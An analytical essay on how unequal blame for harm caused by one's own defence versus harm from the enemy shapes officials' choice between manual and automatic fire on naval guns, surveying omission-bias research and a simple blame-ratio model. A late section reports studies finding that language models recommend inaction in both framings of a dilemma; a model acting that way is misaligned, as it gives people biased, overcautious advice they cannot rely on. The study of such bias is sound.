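# Omission bias and unequal blame in decisions to automate defence

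## The two kinds of loss, and how unequal blame changes the decision

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from not acting (omission) less severely than equal harm from acting (commission), and to choose accordingly. It matters in military defence because armed forces have weapons that can detect an incoming missile or drone and fire at it without human approval, and an official has to decide whether to allow this.

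That official risks two kinds of loss. An enemy loss is harm inflicted by an adversary that a faster or more automatic defence might have prevented, such as the death of sailors when a missile hits their ship. An own-system failure is harm that the defence causes by its own mistaken action, such as shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft. More automation usually reduces enemy losses and increases own-system failures. If superiors, courts and the public blamed officials equally for a death of either kind, the official would only need to estimate which option leads to fewer deaths. There is good reason to doubt that they do. Some people expect officials to automate too little, for fear of what the defence might do by mistake. Others expect them to automate too much, because no official wants to explain why a missile got through, or because it is convenient to blame a machine. Still others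 think it right to judge the two losses differently, in which case there may be no error to correct.

### A ship's last line of defence

On 30 January 2024, Yemen's Houthi movement launched a missile that came within a nautical mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely. Ziezulewicz (2024), in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, reported that the ship destroyed it with its Phalanx, a cannon that can fire 4,500 rounds a minute. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers a nautical mile in five to six seconds. Such attacks have continued. Another destroyer, USS Spruance, shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on its latest deployment, according to Bahtic (2026) in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*.

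Phalanx has two main modes. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer identifies the threat, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without a human command. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for one of the US Navy's weapons laboratories, writes that the purpose of this class of weapon is to act faster than humans can react. Larger shipboard systems present the same choice. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes software that links a ship's sensors and weapons. The software either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and launches the decoys itself.

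Someone has to choose between manual and automatic mode before any missile appears. In manual mode, an operator can compare the radar track with known flights and may notice that the contact is a friendly helicopter. This check takes seconds, which a ship can spare when it faces one slow drone but may not have when it faces several missiles at once. Automatic mode saves those seconds, but a friendly pilot who strays into the wrong place at the wrong speed may die before anyone on board sees the mistake.

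An official can change the mix of the two kinds of loss by choosing manual or automatic control, but neither mode eliminates either kind. In 1996 the Phalanx of a Japanese destroyer, the Yugiri, shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during a gunnery exercise. Both airmen ejected and survived. According to National Security Journal, the review board concluded that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) attributes the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by USS Vincennes in 1988 to a crew that rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system. An automatic gun can miss, and it protects nobody while it is off, as on USS Stark, where thirty-seven sailors died with a working Phalanx aboard, according to Military Machine.

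### Levels of human control

Under human approval, the system may not act until a person authorises the particular action. Under supervised automation, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full automation, it acts with nobody in a position to stop it. The difference between supervised and full automation depends as much on how much time the person has to intervene as on whether they have a means of doing so. An operator with a working cut-off switch but only five seconds to use it formally supervises the gun, but may in practice have little chance of stopping it from firing.

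American policy uses different terms for these arrangements. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one that engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An "autonomous" weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. This category includes "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can step in and end an engagement, so an American official who speaks of an autonomous weapon may mean one under human supervision. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the semi-autonomous category roughly to a human "in the loop" and the operator-supervised category to a human "on the loop", terms common in the academic literature.

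The match with human approval is loose in one respect, because the directive counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific target group. An operator can approve the whole flight once and leave the order and timing of the shots to the computer. The amount of human judgment involved in an approval therefore depends on how large a group it covers.

The level of control is also a choice about how to use a weapon, separate from the choice of what to buy. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers on the subject, describe autonomy as a spectrum in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate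 (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026). They note that since the 1980s the Patriot air-defence missile and the Navy's close-in guns have been able to fire faster than any human. Many ships can therefore already fire automatically, and the official decides whether to use that capability.

American rules leave that decision fairly open. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The Department of Defense's directive does require senior officials to review new autonomous weapons, but it exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against objects such as missiles, when attacks are too fast or too large for slower methods. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting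 the mission, rather than reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. This definition implies that holding fire can also do harm, but the directive sets no rate for trading deaths from unintended engagements against deaths from failing to engage.

The rules are also changing. A 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of targeting doctrine that includes an expected shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Targeting doctrine mostly concerns attack, but a captain makes the same shift when he turns the key from manual to automatic.

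### Acts, omissions and the default

People will usually see an enemy loss as harm by omission, because the official could have allowed automatic fire and did not. They will usually see an own-system failure as harm by commission, because a weapon that the official had allowed to fire automatically killed someone. These judgements depend on the default, the option that takes effect if nobody decides anything, because people tend to see keeping to the default as doing nothing. If standing orders keep a ship's gun in manual mode, a captain who switches it to automatic has acted. But if the orders keep it in automatic mode, the captain acts by switching it to manual. If a missile then kills sailors, their deaths look much more like his doing than they would if manual had been the default, even if the gun, the missile and the number of dead are the same.

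Governments can deliberately change a default. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that an American memorandum of October 2026 on counter-drone weapons requires approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to give written reasons for any refusal. If an official has not decided on a request within 30 days, the unit that made it notifies the office of the Secretary of War. Officials could once leave a request unanswered without having decided anything, but doing so now creates a record that they held it up. The memorandum covers permission to use the equipment, not automatic fire. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version followed in November.

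Omission bias is different from the "errors of omission" described in research on automation bias, the habit of leaning too heavily on a machine's advice. In that research, an "error of omission" means that a user failed to act because the machine gave no alert, and an "error of commission" means that the user followed bad advice. Kahn and colleagues use the terms this way, and in the same paper cite a separate finding on omission bias, that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the outcomes are equal.

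Whether omission bias is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. *Do no harm* (Baron, 1996) uses a utilitarian standard. An official who must approve or refuse a vaccine should ask which choice leaves fewer people sick, and it should not matter whether he causes the sickness through side effects or fails to prevent it. Baron allows one exception, for decisions that custom or law gives to somebody else. Stepping in then weakens a useful division of responsibility, and that harm also counts. An official whose job is to set the rules for a ship's defence can hardly claim this exception, since the decision is his.

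Blame avoidance means choosing the option that exposes the chooser to the least blame, whatever its expected results. An unbiased official who expects biased people to judge him will take their bias into account, and so may decide as if he shared it.

Automation complicates this further, because he may escape blame entirely. An accountability gap exists when an autonomous system causes harm and no person can fairly or practically be held responsible for it. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, lists accountability among the serious concerns that the American directive fails to address.

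### The blame ratio

A small model shows how these pieces interact. All the figures in it are illustrative.

A navy is choosing between human approval and automatic fire. Automatic fire would prevent E deaths a year at the enemy's hands, and would add S deaths a year from own-system failure. A neutral judge who counts every death once automates if

E > S.

An official who wants to avoid blame does a different sum. The blame ratio, r, is the blame he expects for one unit of own-system failure, divided by the blame he expects for one equal unit of enemy loss. If a death at the enemy's hands brings him one unit of blame, a death from the navy's own gun brings him r units. Automation relieves him of E units and loads him with r times S, so he automates if

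E > r × S.

With r = 1 he decides exactly as the neutral judge would.

In case A, automation cuts yearly deaths at the enemy's hands from 10 to 4 (E = 6) and raises own-system deaths from 1 to 4 (S = 3). Total deaths fall from 11 to 8, so automation saves three lives a year. An official with r = 3, who is blamed three times as much for an own-system death as for a death at the enemy's hands, rejects automation because 6 is less than 3 × 3 = 9. He would receive 10 + (3 × 1) = 13 units of blame under human approval and 4 + (3 × 4) = 16 under automation.

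In case B, automation cuts deaths at the enemy's hands only from 10 to 7 a year (E = 3) and raises own-system deaths from 1 to 7 (S = 6), so total deaths rise from 11 to 14. An official with r = 1/3 adopts it anyway, because E is 3 and rS is only 2. A ratio that low would suit a country where people blame officials much less for a mistaken shot, which they see as an accident of war, than for a lost ship.

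Unequal blame leads the official to the wrong decision only when E divided by S falls between 1 and r. Almost any official will adopt a defence that saves ten people for each one it kills, and reject one that kills ten for each one it saves. Closer decisions are more likely to go wrong, and the further r is from 1, the more of them are at risk. E divided by S is 2 in case A and 1/2 in case B, so any r between 1/2 and 2 gives the right answer in both.

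Baron describes a vaccination experiment in which the reluctant subjects would accept, on average, about five deaths from a vaccine to prevent ten from flu. That corresponds to a ratio of 2, at which the official in case A is indifferent. But the experiment measured how people chose in a hypothetical case about children, and it can't be used to predict how much blame an admiral should expect.

### Harsh judgment and escaped blame

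The ratio mixes two quite different things, and it helps to separate them:

r = k × s.

Here k is how much more harshly people judge a harmful act than an equally harmful omission, and s is the share of the blame for a machine's error that reaches the official. The rest may fall on the manufacturer or the operator on watch, and some may fall on nobody, which is the accountability gap again. An operator blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over is called a moral crumple zone. How the law divides responsibility for machine errors affects s, as do inquiries and newspapers.

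Suppose that people judge acts three times as harshly as omissions, so that k = 3 throughout.

| Share of blame reaching the official (s) | Blame ratio (r) | Case A: automation saves 3 lives | Case B: automation costs 3 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Rejects (6 < 9): wrong | Rejects (3 < 18): right |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Adopts (6 > 1.8): right | Rejects (3 < 3.6): right |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Adopts (6 > 0.9): right | Adopts (3 > 1.8): wrong |

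With s = 0.2, the official gets both cases right by luck. The public judges his acts three times as harshly as the neutral judge does, but he escapes four fifths of the blame, and the two distortions nearly cancel. If s falls to 0.1, so that he escapes nine tenths of the blame, he adopts the defence that loses three lives a year.

Correcting one distortion alone can therefore make the decision worse. Suppose k = 3 and s = 0.2. If the public is persuaded to judge acts and omissions alike, r drops to 0.2, and the official adopts the harmful system in case B. If instead the official is made fully answerable for the machine while the public's judgment stays the same, r rises to 3, and he rejects the life-saving system in case A. To predict which way officials lean, one needs to know how much of the blame reaches them as well as how harshly people judge acts.

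### Where the model is too simple

The model applies the same ratio to all own-system deaths, including the one that occurs each year under human approval. But a person gave the order that led to that death, and the official responsible for that person may get the full three units of blame, compared with 0.6 for a machine's error. On that assumption, the lucky result at s = 0.2 disappears. In case B, the official's blame falls from 10 + 3 = 13 under human approval to 7 + 4.2 = 11.2 under automation, so he adopts the automated system even though it causes three more deaths overall. If automation does reduce officials' blame, part of its appeal is that they get less blame for mistakes that people were already making.

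The model also assumes that everyone can see E. After the switch in case A, an inquiry can name the four people the defence killed but not the six it saved, because the attacks that would have killed them failed. Navies publish their interceptions, as the US Navy did for the Spruance, but a tally of missiles shot down does not show how many would have hit, or how many an operator in manual mode would have stopped anyway. Observers who credit only half of the prevented deaths in case A will see three lives saved against three lost. They will conclude that a good system has no net benefit, even if they judge acts and omissions by the same standard.

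Blame also depends on who dies and how many die at once. An enemy missile mostly kills the ship's own crew, while a mistaken shot may kill the navy's own pilots, an ally's pilots, or the passengers of a foreign airline, and the public at home may react very differently to these deaths. If an official expects r = 5 for compatriots and r = 0.3 for foreigners, he will reject the life-saving system in case A when his own pilots are at risk, and adopt the harmful system in case B when foreigners are. Shooting down an airliner with two hundred people aboard is likely to bring him more blame than two hundred deaths spread over twenty years, but the model adds up deaths year by year and so treats the two as the same.

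Finally, automation may change the blame for enemy losses, which the model fixes at one unit each. Once a fleet has an automatic mode, people will ask why it was off whenever a sailor dies without it. Suppose this doubles the blame for deaths caused by the enemy under human approval. In case A, the cautious official with r = 3 then faces 20 + 3 = 23 units if he keeps human approval and 16 if he automates, so he automates, even though the blame for mistaken shots has not changed. The effect can also favour human approval. If a missile gets past an automatic defence, an inquiry may ask why the official removed a trained operator's judgment from the process, and hold him partly responsible for deaths that would once have been blamed on the enemy.

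## The view that fear of causing harm leads to too little automation

When a ship's gun shoots down one of the navy's own helicopters, an inquiry can trace the deaths to the person who switched the gun to automatic and the more senior person who allowed it. When a missile gets past a gun in manual mode and kills sailors, blame falls mainly on the people who fired it, because they meant to kill, even if the operator was slow or the standing orders were unwise. Officials are therefore more exposed to blame for deaths caused by their own systems than for deaths caused by the enemy.

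If superiors, newspapers and courts look for an author in this way, the official's blame ratio is above 1, and he will turn down some defences that would save lives, as the cautious official did in case A. He need not be timid or misinformed. He may know how many sailors automatic fire would save, and also know that nobody will hold a hearing about their deaths if he leaves the gun in manual.

Vaccine makers have faced a similar choice. *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) describes two polio vaccines. The Sabin vaccine was safer overall but occasionally caused polio, whereas the Salk vaccine sometimes failed to prevent it. Courts held the producer of the Sabin vaccine liable for cases the vaccine had caused, but nobody had sued the producer of the Salk vaccine. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would have sold the Salk vaccine, even though it was less safe overall.

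Ritov and Baron also recall a 1972 argument about seeding hurricanes, which means scattering particles into a storm to weaken it. Seeding would have reduced the total damage, but some of the damage would have fallen on different people, and officials would have been responsible to them. According to the argument, a government could therefore justify leaving the storm alone. An automatic gun similarly shifts harm from the ship's crew to whoever is flying nearby.

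### Deaths from a disease and deaths from its vaccine

Ritov and Baron asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 children in every 10,000. A vaccine prevents it in everyone, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students had to name the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. At any rate below 10, fewer children would die with the vaccine than without it. Yet only 9% of the students answered 9 or 10. Most (57%) answered between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine.

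The share of students who accepted a rate of 9 rose to 47% when the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the disease anyway. Many had objected to causing the death of a child who would otherwise have lived. An automatic gun causes this kind of death, since the friendly pilot was in no danger until the ship opened fire. Cost did not explain the reluctance, since raising the price of the vaccine from $2 to $10 a child left nearly all the answers unchanged.

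In a second experiment, 28 students decided whether to vaccinate their own child and whether to support a compulsory vaccination law. On average, they would accept up to about 5.5 deaths from the vaccine in 10,000, close to the five that Baron gives for reluctant subjects. They gave nearly the same answers about the law as about their own child, so the reluctance extends to public policy.

Two variants of this experiment closely resemble the choice between manual and automatic fire. In one, the vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails, so some vaccinated children die of flu. The students accepted about 7 deaths from such failures, compared with 5.5 from side effects, so they tolerated a vaccine's failure to protect more than harm it caused. But their limit was still below 9, even though a vaccine that cuts deaths from 10 to 9 saves a child. Some of their reluctance therefore had nothing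 to do with causing death. Perhaps they wanted a clear benefit before bothering with any intervention.

In the other variant, 100 of every 10,000 children are susceptible to the side effects, but no available test can show which ones. The overall risk is the same as before. The students accepted only about 4.5 deaths, and about 3 when they read that the danger came from a chemical in the child's body. Engineers may know what sort of aircraft an automatic gun is likely to mistake for a missile, but not which pilot will stray into its path. If officials react as these students did, a fuller account of how the gun fails will make them more reluctant to switch it on, even if they expect the same number of failures.

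The number of disease deaths people would accept to avoid one vaccine death varied widely in these experiments. Ritov and Baron later reversed the question, asking 40 students how many children flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate their own. When the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584, or 258 flu deaths for each vaccine death. When it killed 1,000, the average was 10,693, or about 11 to one. A few huge answers can pull up such averages. Still, the ratio was below 2 when students ticked numbers on a scale and above 250 in one version where they filled in a blank.

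Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether research of this kind shows an omission bias. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, summarise the objections of these and other critics. Vaccination is a complicated moral and social question on which some people hold fixed beliefs, so asking them to weigh probabilities may reveal less than asking whether they would vaccinate.

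Real refusals are also hard to interpret because people may doubt that acting would help. In a postal survey of subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against whooping cough vaccination, 43 of the 103 respondents had not vaccinated their children or would not do so. They were more likely than the other respondents to believe that vaccinating was the more dangerous option, and someone who believes this can refuse without any omission bias. Similarly, an admiral who keeps his guns in manual mode may think that automatic fire would save few sailors. An observer who sees only his decision can't tell whether he fears blame or doubts the benefit.

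### How people judge someone else's act or omission

An official who wants to avoid blame cares about how other people will judge him. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to judge characters in short stories. In one story, John, a club player, is about to play Ivan, a professional, in a tennis final. John knows Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing, although he knows a warning would change Ivan's order. Either way, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins.

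The students saw the endings side by side and rated how immoral John was in each. In one set of 33 answers, ten people thought John worse for recommending the dressing, nobody thought him worse for keeping quiet, and the rest saw no difference. In another story, a driver called Lyle causes an accident and tells the police that the other driver did it. A witness, Ellen, either backs up his lie or says nothing. Her silence resembles a defence that failed to fire, because someone else does the harm and she lets him. Across their experiments, Spranca and colleagues found that subjects often rated the harmful omission as less immoral than the harmful act, even when the intention and result were the same.

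Critics suspected that the side-by-side layout produced the difference, so Jamison and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 313 American participants and showed each person only one ending of each story. Participants who read about a harmful act still rated it as more immoral (d = 0.45 to 0.47) and assigned more responsibility (d = 0.40 to 0.53) than those who read about an omission. Here d is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, divided by the spread of ratings within the groups. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen reader of the act would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen reader of the omission about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

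Earlier work had found more regret after actions that turn out badly, but contrary to the researchers' expectations, these participants associated slightly more regret with inaction. This result weakens one rival explanation for officials' caution, that people avoid acting because they expect to regret it more.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a preregistered meta-analysis of omission bias, combines 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average effect is 0.45, on almost the same scale as Cohen's d, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 (very weak) to 0.77 (strong). Some tests suggested that studies finding the bias were more likely to be published, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. It was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame.

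This last result fits blame avoidance rather well, since it suggests that people blame harmful acts more than they avoid them in their own choices.

But an average effect of 0.45 is not a blame ratio and can't be used as one in the model. Suppose people give an omission 60 points of blame and an equally harmful act 70, with a spread of 22 points in both groups. The effect is about 0.45, but the blame ratio is only 1.17. If the averages are instead 5 and 15 with the same spread, the effect is still about 0.45, but the ratio is 3. In case A, an official with a ratio of 1.17 adopts the life-saving system, while one with a ratio of 3 rejects it. The meta-analysis supports the claim that people tend to judge harmful acts more harshly, but doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to change an official's decision.

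The stories also differ from the official's situation because John wants Ivan to fall ill, while an official who authorises automatic fire wants nobody to die and has to choose between risks. Ritov and Baron report a closer test by Spranca and colleagues. In it, a disease has a 20% chance of killing the patient, and a treatment cures the disease but has a 15% chance of killing the patient. In 13% of cases, subjects refused the treatment, saying they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the probabilities were reversed, they preferred the treatment in only 2% of cases. The result was equally strong whether they took the part of a patient, a physician or a public-health official deciding for many people.

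Most people who imagined themselves as officials chose the option with fewer deaths, but a minority can still block a proposal that needs several signatures. Suppose three officials must each approve a life-saving system, and each has an independent 13% chance of refusing because he does not want to cause deaths. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.87³, or about 34%.

### Why failing to act seems to cause nothing

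Many subjects defended their leniency towards omissions by saying that an omission doesn't cause the outcome. *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations* (Cushman and Young, 2011) tested whether this belief explains the moral judgment or is merely an excuse for it.

Moral judgments and judgments about cause can each influence the other. People hold a driver more responsible for causing a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present. They may therefore call a harmful act more of a cause because they already disapprove of it. To get round this problem, Cushman and Young paired each moral story with a harmless one. In the moral version, Ed is driving five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging from his car. If he keeps up his speed, the cord will knock a climber off a cliff, and if he slows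 down, the five will die. Jack is in the same hurry, but his climber is already about to fall and could grab the cord if Jack slowed down. Both men drive on. In the harmless version, each man is late for the theatre, and a rock takes the place of the climber.

Nobody has a reason to disapprove of letting a rock fall, so if people still think that Ed caused the fall more than Jack did, moral disapproval can't explain it. Cushman and Young found that the difference between acts and omissions affects judgments about cause in harmless cases, and that it affects moral judgment mainly through them.

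When observers learn of a death, they look for its cause and blame whatever they identify. If a ship's own defensive system fails and kills someone, they find a gun that fired and the official who let it fire. If an enemy missile kills sailors, they find the missile and the people who launched it, and this conspicuous cause makes the official's decision seem less like a cause. Spranca and colleagues argue that the error lies in how observers identify the cause. For a person making a decision, what matters is whether another option would have changed the outcome, and a second culprit does not alter that. If automatic fire would have stopped the missile, the sailors' deaths depended on the choice of manual mode as well as on the enemy.

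The effect may be stronger in war than in these experiments. An enemy, unlike flu or gravity, means to kill, so observers have good reason to direct their anger at him. However, none of the experiments involved a hostile armed force, so the size of any increase is a guess.

### Omission as a way to avoid punishment

People also choose omissions because they expect to be punished less for them, as an online game played for small sums of money showed. One player, the owner, received a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 cents or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the time run out, a computer program gave the taker 85 cents and destroyed the other 15, leaving the owner with nothing. Letting the time run out was worse for both players than taking 90 cents.

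When nobody could punish the takers, 28% of them let the time run out. That share rose to 51% when a third person could cut their earnings by up to 30 cents. The takers had correctly expected third parties to punish them less for letting the time run out. Third parties deducted an average of 20.8 cents for actively taking 90 cents, but only 14.4 cents for letting the time run out, even though the owner then lost everything. In a second version of the game, which added the option of an even split, the share who let the time run out rose similarly, from 21% to 49%.

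A follow-up removed the timer's role, so that takers could reach the wasteful outcome only by choosing it. Few did, and the threat of punishment made no clear difference to how many. Third parties deducted nearly the full 30 cents for this choice, far more than they did for an ordinary selfish choice or for the same loss when the timer had caused it.

In a navy, an official can let the time run out by leaving the standing orders unchanged. He may do this even if he doesn't believe manual mode is safer, because he expects a board of inquiry to judge an unchanged order less harshly than a changed one. The American memorandum on counter-drone weapons makes such delay harder, at least for requests to use the equipment, because it puts an official's delay on record.

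The game also gives a rough measure of unequal punishment. Third parties punished the act about 1.4 times as heavily as the omission in the first version, and about 1.5 times in the second. At those ratios, the official in case A would still adopt the automated system, because it saves two people for each additional person it kills. The stakes were tiny and the takers were selfish, so the figures can't be applied to an admiral. But they show that a moderate difference in punishment can produce a widespread preference for omission.

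The owners, who were the victims, instead rated the omission about as wrong as the act. The families of sailors killed by a missile may likewise not excuse an official just because the enemy fired it. If so, lenient judgments of omissions come mostly from people who were not harmed, such as investigators, journalists and voters. Officials will then feel safer with a loss caused by the enemy when the bereaved have little influence.

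### Harm from a protector

In an own-system failure, unlike most harmful acts, the harm comes from a device meant to protect. Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in *Betrayal aversion*, studied how people respond to such harm by offering them a choice between two airbags. With the first, a driver in a serious accident has a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance is 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the force of the airbag itself will kill the driver. Most people preferred the first, even though the second is much safer, with a total risk of 1.01%. When the additional 0.01% came from a source other than the protective device, most people chose the safer option.

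In the model's terms, the second airbag prevents a hundred deaths for each one it causes. The model's prediction that almost any official will adopt a defence that saves ten people for each one it kills therefore seems too strong, at least for people choosing on their own behalf. An official who reports to such people may find that a single death from the ship's own gun outweighs shooting down many missiles.

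Koehler and Gershoff also found that people assigned more punishment to a harmful act when the person responsible had a duty or had promised to protect against that harm. A navy pilot relies on the fleet's guns to defend him, so being killed by them is a betrayal in this sense. Betrayal aversion should therefore add more to the blame for killing the navy's own people than for killing strangers, such as the passengers of a foreign airliner, who did not rely on the ship for protection. This is one reason to expect the blame ratio to depend on who the victims are.

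Ritov and Baron's experiment with the failing vaccine found an effect in the same direction, but a far smaller one. The airbag risk was both tiny and a risk of betrayal, and people may reject such a risk outright without weighing its size. That would resemble the response of the 23% of students who would tolerate no vaccine deaths. If so, an official's reaction would depend heavily on whether he can claim that the defence never kills its own side.

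### Accountability and the status quo

Officials may not always choose better when they must explain their decisions. In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) had participants act as drug regulators and judge whether a drug with both benefits and dangerous side effects should be on the market. Participants tolerated more danger if the drug was already on sale than if they would have to admit it to the market. Those who expected to justify their decisions to others favoured the existing situation more strongly when changing it would create victims, and were also inclined to delay the decision or pass it to somebody else.

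An official who reviews an automatic gun is in much the same position as these regulators. If the fleet requires human approval to fire and he authorises automatic fire, any friendly pilot the gun kills dies because of a change he made. A public hearing on weapons policy might make him more cautious without improving his estimate of the deaths.

When a fleet already uses automatic fire, returning to manual fire is the change that creates victims. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov varied the status quo independently of whether acting led to the better or worse outcome, so that they could separate people's preference for the status quo from their reluctance to act. People always judged acts that led to the worse outcome more harshly than omissions that did. If acting itself attracts blame, fear of causing harm leads to too little automation mainly where human approval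 is the default.

### Whether professionals are different

Most of this evidence comes from students and paid online participants. Military officers train for decisions about life and death, so one can reasonably object that they would not refuse a life-saving defence for fear of an accident. Ritov and Baron note that people sometimes show the opposite bias when the decision maker holds a position of responsibility.

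Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main comparison covered easier trials in which participants could check the answer themselves and the AI contradicted their first choice.

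The cadets changed a correct answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. An analysis of only the trials with wrong AI advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and familiarity with AI, predicted that cadets would follow the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still in progress, but the amount of testing made almost no difference to the public.

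Training did not have the same effect on the opposite error, sticking to a wrong answer against correct AI advice. Cadets did this in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would reject good advice less often than the public. Among the cadets, this error was eleven times as common as following bad advice. They may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI.

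The study is only indirect evidence on whether there is too little automation. It measured how much participants relied on advice, and none of them expected to be blamed for a death. The analysis treats mistaking a friend for an enemy and mistaking an enemy for a friend as the same kind of error, although omission bias concerns the difference between them. The cadets also made identifications one by one, whereas the official decides in advance whether the system may fire without human approval. The results suggest that military training can improve people's use of a machine without making them more willing to accept its advice when that advice is right, but they are not evidence that officers expect equal blame for the losses from these two errors.

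### Language models as advisers

Officials may also ask language models for advice, and these models can show omission bias too. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), which used 13 pairs of stories, found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people.

Lee and colleagues built a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured by the road. In the first version, a friend who can kill it painlessly is waiting for an instruction, and the model must say whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether to stop the friend. To be consistent about the outcome, a model should answer yes and then no, which has the deer killed in both versions, or no and then yes, which spares it in both.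 A model that answers no both times has recommended inaction whatever the result, and the researchers count this as omission bias.

Among eight models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. In each of three model families, the larger model had a lower rate than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had the highest rate of the reverse error, recommending action in both versions 23% of the time.

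These rates probably overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues selected pairs on which models role-playing different moral philosophers disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on the selected pairs but about 17% on random samples from the full set of 657. Their study also had no human participants, so the claim that models are more biased than people rests on the earlier study's 13 pairs. None of the eight models was among the leading systems of 2026.

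Prompting a model to reason more had mixed effects. The rate fell when the model reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle before answering. It rose when the model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and when it reasoned through the same situation with the default reversed, although that sounds like a direct remedy for omission bias.

A model with this bias would tend to advise a captain to leave a gun in its current mode, whether manual or automatic. Where human approval is the default, the model would make him more cautious, and he could cite its advice to an inquiry. But he could not count on getting the same advice twice. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to small changes in the prompt, such as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to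 "(A)" and "(B)".

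## The view that fear of failing to defend leads to too much automation

The navy gives a captain the job of defending his ship, and his crew sail with him on that understanding. If he leaves his gun in manual mode during an attack and a missile it could have stopped gets through, people are unlikely to accept that he merely did nothing. Judgments of John, the tennis player who kept quiet while his opponent, Ivan, ordered the wrong salad dressing, are therefore a poor guide to judgments of naval officers, because John had never undertaken to look after Ivan.

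An official who expects this reaction fears losing people to the enemy more than losing them to his own system. If the gun kills a friendly pilot, he can call it a terrible accident in a fight the enemy started, but if the ship burns, he has to explain why its gun was in manual mode. His blame ratio is below 1, and if it is low enough, he will adopt the defence in case B, which kills more people than it saves.

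### Duty and rank

The law already treats some omissions this way. Baron gives the example of a patient who can sue his own doctor for failing to warn him of a dangerous condition, but can't sue a stranger for the same failure. The doctor made an implicit promise by agreeing to treat the patient, and breaks it by saying nothing.

In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) tested whether ordinary moral judgments also depend on roles. In three experiments, subjects read stories that varied in how close the wrongdoer and victim were (friends or strangers, for instance) and whether they were of equal rank. Subjects judged both a harmful omission, such as withholding the truth, and an equivalent act, such as lying. They judged the act worse, but the gap was larger when the wrongdoer's role carried little responsibility. Baron describes one story in which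 somebody selling a car fails to mention a possible fault. Subjects thought this worse when the buyer was a friend rather than a stranger. They thought lying about the fault was almost equally bad whoever the buyer was.

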